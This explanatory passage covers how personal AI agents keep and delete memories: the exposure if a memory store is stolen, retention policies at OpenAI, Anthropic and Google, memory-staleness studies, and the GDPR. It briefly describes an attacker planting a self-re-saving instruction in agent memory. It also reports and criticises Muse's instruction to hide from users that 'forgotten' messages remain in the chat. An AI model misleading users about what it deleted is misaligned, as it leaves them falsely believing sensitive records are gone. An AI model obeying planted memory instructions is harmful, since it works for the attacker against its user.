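Ten a day is far more than the ChatGPT users in Garimella's data accumulated, but an agent that reads email and updates its pages on people every hour could plausibly save that many.

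A thief who copies the store once, after a year, gets 92% fewer entries under the 30-day limit. The limit helps less against a thief who keeps access, who would see the original 300 entries and 3,650 new ones over a second year. Expiry also doesn't delete copies already taken from the store. LastPass customers had a similar problem, because changing their master passwords didn't protect vault copies that had already been stolen.

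The limit works only if the software erases expired entries promptly. If a provider hides an entry after 30 days and takes up to 30 more days to erase it, its systems may hold 600 entries while the user sees 300.

Expiry also helps against prompt injection, because an instruction that an attacker has planted in memory would expire along with everything else. The attacker could try to get around this by including a command for the agent to save the instruction again.

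### Why the most sensitive facts may be worth keeping

Deleting by age alone would remove some of the most useful facts. The time of the scan is useless by Thursday afternoon, but the back problem behind it may affect flights, furniture and appointments for decades, and family ties last even longer. An agent that forgets every month who the user's sister is will be irritating, and it may also be easier to fool with a message from someone pretending to be her. But exempting these lasting facts from deletion leaves the most revealing part of the store for a thief to take. In the last row of the table, the permanent entries outnumber the temporary ones within a year, although real growth would probably slow because people have a limited number of relatives and illnesses.

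A designer could instead compare what an entry is worth with what it puts at risk. Keeping it for another year makes sense if:

uses per year × value of each use > yearly chance of theft × harm if stolen

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent uses the note about the back problem 20 times a year and saves the user 50 cents' worth of trouble each time, or $10 a year. If the store has a 1% chance of theft each year and exposure of the note would do $500 of harm, the expected harm is $5 a year, so the note is worth keeping. A note that the user once consulted a divorce lawyer might save 50 cents' worth of trouble once a year and do $2,000 of harm if exposed. Its expected harm of $20 a year is greater than its benefit.

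Users may again overlook harm to other people, such as the harm to the sister if a thief read a note about her illness. Sometimes a less specific entry avoids the choice. For example, "book aisle seats" is nearly as useful to the assistant as the diagnosis and reveals much less.

### Everywhere the scan might be

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* gives unusually complete instructions for removing a fact. The table applies them to the scan and also covers copies that no setting controls.

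| Copy | Example | How it goes away |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entry and summary | "Hospital scan Thursday 9:00" | The user deletes both in the memory settings |
| Original message | Monday's chat, including an archived one | The user deletes the chat |
| Saved file | The hospital's letter | The user deletes it from the file library |
| Search index | The entry's embedding | The provider's software has to remove it |
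| Logs | A record of the deleted memory | OpenAI may keep such logs for up to 30 days |
| Backups | Last week's copy of the database | The provider overwrites or deletes it on its own schedule |
| Connected services | The hospital's email in the user's mailbox | The user deletes it there |
| Other people's accounts | A reply to a colleague that mentions the scan | The user can only ask |

Missing one copy of the data can undo the deletion of the others. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. The option to delete the summary and turn memory off leaves the chats in place, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory on again. Disconnecting a mailbox stops future access but does not remove past conversations that used the mail. The "Don't mention this again" option deletes nothing and only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the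 subject up.

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, backups may keep a deleted library file from a workplace account for up to 30 additional days.

OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, which may explain why the ForgetMeNot audit could still get some facts out of ChatGPT 48 hours after deletion. Information that a user deletes because of a suspected break-in may therefore not be gone the same day.

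### What Muse forgets

TIME found that telling Muse to forget something does not necessarily erase the message in which the user shared it. Under Muse's internal instructions, the agent must not tell users that their "original messages may remain visible in the chat", or describe this as something Muse failed to erase.

Meta replied that each person "stays in control of their Muse" and can always tell it to forget things, but this does not address the message left in the chat history. Leaving it there is defensible, because most people would be surprised if a remark to the agent rewrote their chat history, and anyone can scroll up and see the message. Telling the agent not to mention it is harder to defend. Someone who asks an assistant to forget a miscarriage probably believes that the record is gone, and Muse could tell them in one more sentence to check the chat as well. A thief with a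 stolen session could read the message there, and the agent might read it too.

A careful user could search Muse's files for "scan" after asking it to forget the appointment, but TIME doubts that most users know the files exist.

### How long deleted chats last

The main chatbots publish rules for how long they keep conversations, which determine how long a fact can survive outside the memory list.

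| Assistant | If the user does nothing | After the user deletes a chat | What can last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chats stay until the user deletes them | OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days | Chats already separated from the account and stripped of identifying details, and data OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
| Claude | No fixed limit for ordinary chats | Anthropic deletes it from its storage within 30 days | De-identified data for up to five years if the user allows training, and flagged chats for up to two years |
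| Gemini | Google deletes activity after 18 months by default | Google removes it from the user's activity | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which adds that the company may keep data attached to user feedback for five years, so pressing the thumbs-down button on a private conversation may extend how long it is stored. Google's *Gemini* gives the 18-month default, which users can shorten, lengthen or turn off. The three-year rule appears in the March 2025 version of the Gemini privacy page (Google, 2025), and Terms.Law, a legal information site, still described it as current in July 2026. Google stores the reviewed chats separately from the user's account, so deleting activity does not delete them.

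Separating a chat from its account is weaker than deletion, because the text may still identify its author, as the Berlin engineer's details did.

### When old notes make an agent worse

Deleting notes can make an agent more useful, because old notes become outdated. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that learned from experience which tool to use for each kind of task. Partway through, the right tool changed without warning. An "append-only" memory, which keeps every note in use, worked well until then. Once the change was complete, the agent succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. In a second simulation, in which users' preferences reversed, the success rates were 14% with append-only memory and 84% with none.

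The outdated note does damage because it is still on the right subject. If the hospital moves the scan to Friday, a search for "scan" finds the Thursday entry as easily as the new one. As Zhou and colleagues show, memory becomes worse than none when:

chance of retrieving the outdated note × chance of following it > benefit from notes that are still correct

If the software retrieves the old Thursday entry 60% of the time and the agent follows it in half of those cases, the entry causes errors 30% of the time. The rest of the store has to raise the success rate by more than 30 percentage points for the store to help overall.

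The researchers' own system, TEPA, files each note under a subject and withdraws it after enough newer evidence contradicts it. It succeeded 95% of the time after the tool changed and 87% of the time after the preferences changed. Over the whole preference test, though, it was statistically indistinguishable from having no memory, so its method only avoided harm in that setting.

Scripted programs made the decisions in these simulations. A language model that saw both entries might notice the conflict and ask which was right. In a separate test of updated facts, a real model answered 58% of questions correctly with append-only memory and 89% when each new fact replaced the old one. TEPA also got 89%. Simple replacement may therefore be enough when the new fact is stated plainly, as it would be in an email from the hospital.

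TEPA moves withdrawn notes to an archive instead of deleting them, so it does not reduce what a thief could steal. The archive lets someone check why the agent behaved as it did, and lets the system restore a note if the old fact becomes true again. A designer who also wanted the privacy benefit would have to erase the archive and lose both abilities.

### The case for keeping more

The basic difficulty, according to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), is that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. A Korean summary of the report, 박 (2026), *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, covers an experiment in which Claude answered a series of database questions, each in a new session, with only saved notes carried over. Claude Opus 5.5 performed worse without the notes, scoring 0.655 on average compared with 0.838 with them.

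Another of Anthropic's tests shows that a model can play the video game *Pokémon Red* well without keeping hundreds of files. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that the older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 played for 10,000 steps, filled 413 files with notes on battles, items and characters, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and tested rules and won four badges, though *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) gives the number of files as ten. Fable 5 is a far more capable model and would presumably have played better with any number of files, so the test doesn't show that a smaller memory improves play.

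Choosing the few notes by a fixed rule worked less well. When Anthropic made the agent record only its failures, memory helped it less. A rule against saving anything about health might likewise make a personal agent lose useful facts.

The harder problem for minimization is that full transcripts are useful for correcting notes. In the game, Claude recorded a building's position incorrectly and kept walking into the same trap. It recovered after "dreaming", a review the software runs between sessions. During that review, the model compared the note with the original log and rewrote it. If the user had deleted the log, the model would have had nothing to check the note against.

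Kumar (2026), who writes for the agent company Hatchery, reports in *The bitter lesson for agent memory* that an agent searching its complete log of past events matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming added nothing for strong models. Kumar's explanation is that any summary discards details before anyone knows which question they will answer. If this holds for personal agents, the most useful memory store is also the one that would give a thief the most information.

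These results measure how well the agent works but not what a theft would expose. Piet and colleagues measured both performance and security when they tested filters on what an agent saves, but they tested against planted instructions rather than theft of notes. More tests that measure both would help. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that the field concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving information than on discarding it.

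### What European law requires

The GDPR already contains most of these ideas. Its data minimization principle limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and its storage limitation principle bars organisations from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. "Necessary" is hard to define for a general-purpose assistant, because a provider can argue that it might need almost anything. It is easier to argue that the assistant no longer needs details that are out of date, such as the time of last month's scan.

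People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' legal terms, notes that Article 17 of the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", which European regulators typically take to mean about a month. The 30-day periods at OpenAI and Anthropic fit that reading. The right has exceptions, including for data that an organisation is legally required to keep. An organisation that erases data generally has to tell those it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

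The sister has these rights too, even if she has never used an agent. The GDPR exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes, so the user can keep notes about her, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that supplies the means of keeping them. To use her rights, she would have to learn that a page about her exists and then persuade the provider to find it among millions of private stores. A provider that searched every store for her name would be intruding on its users to protect her. Refusing to save facts about other people would avoid this, but then the agent wouldn't know who she is.

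### When a court stopped the deletions

In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to remove. Users could still delete chats from their history, but in a post on OpenAI's user forum, *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, the poster called this "purely a cosmetic change" and suspected that the order also covered temporary chats.

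The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September, and OpenAI went back to its 30-day deletion schedule. Its current rules still make an exception for legal obligations, so a court could suspend the schedule again, and users might not find out until after they had deleted their chats.
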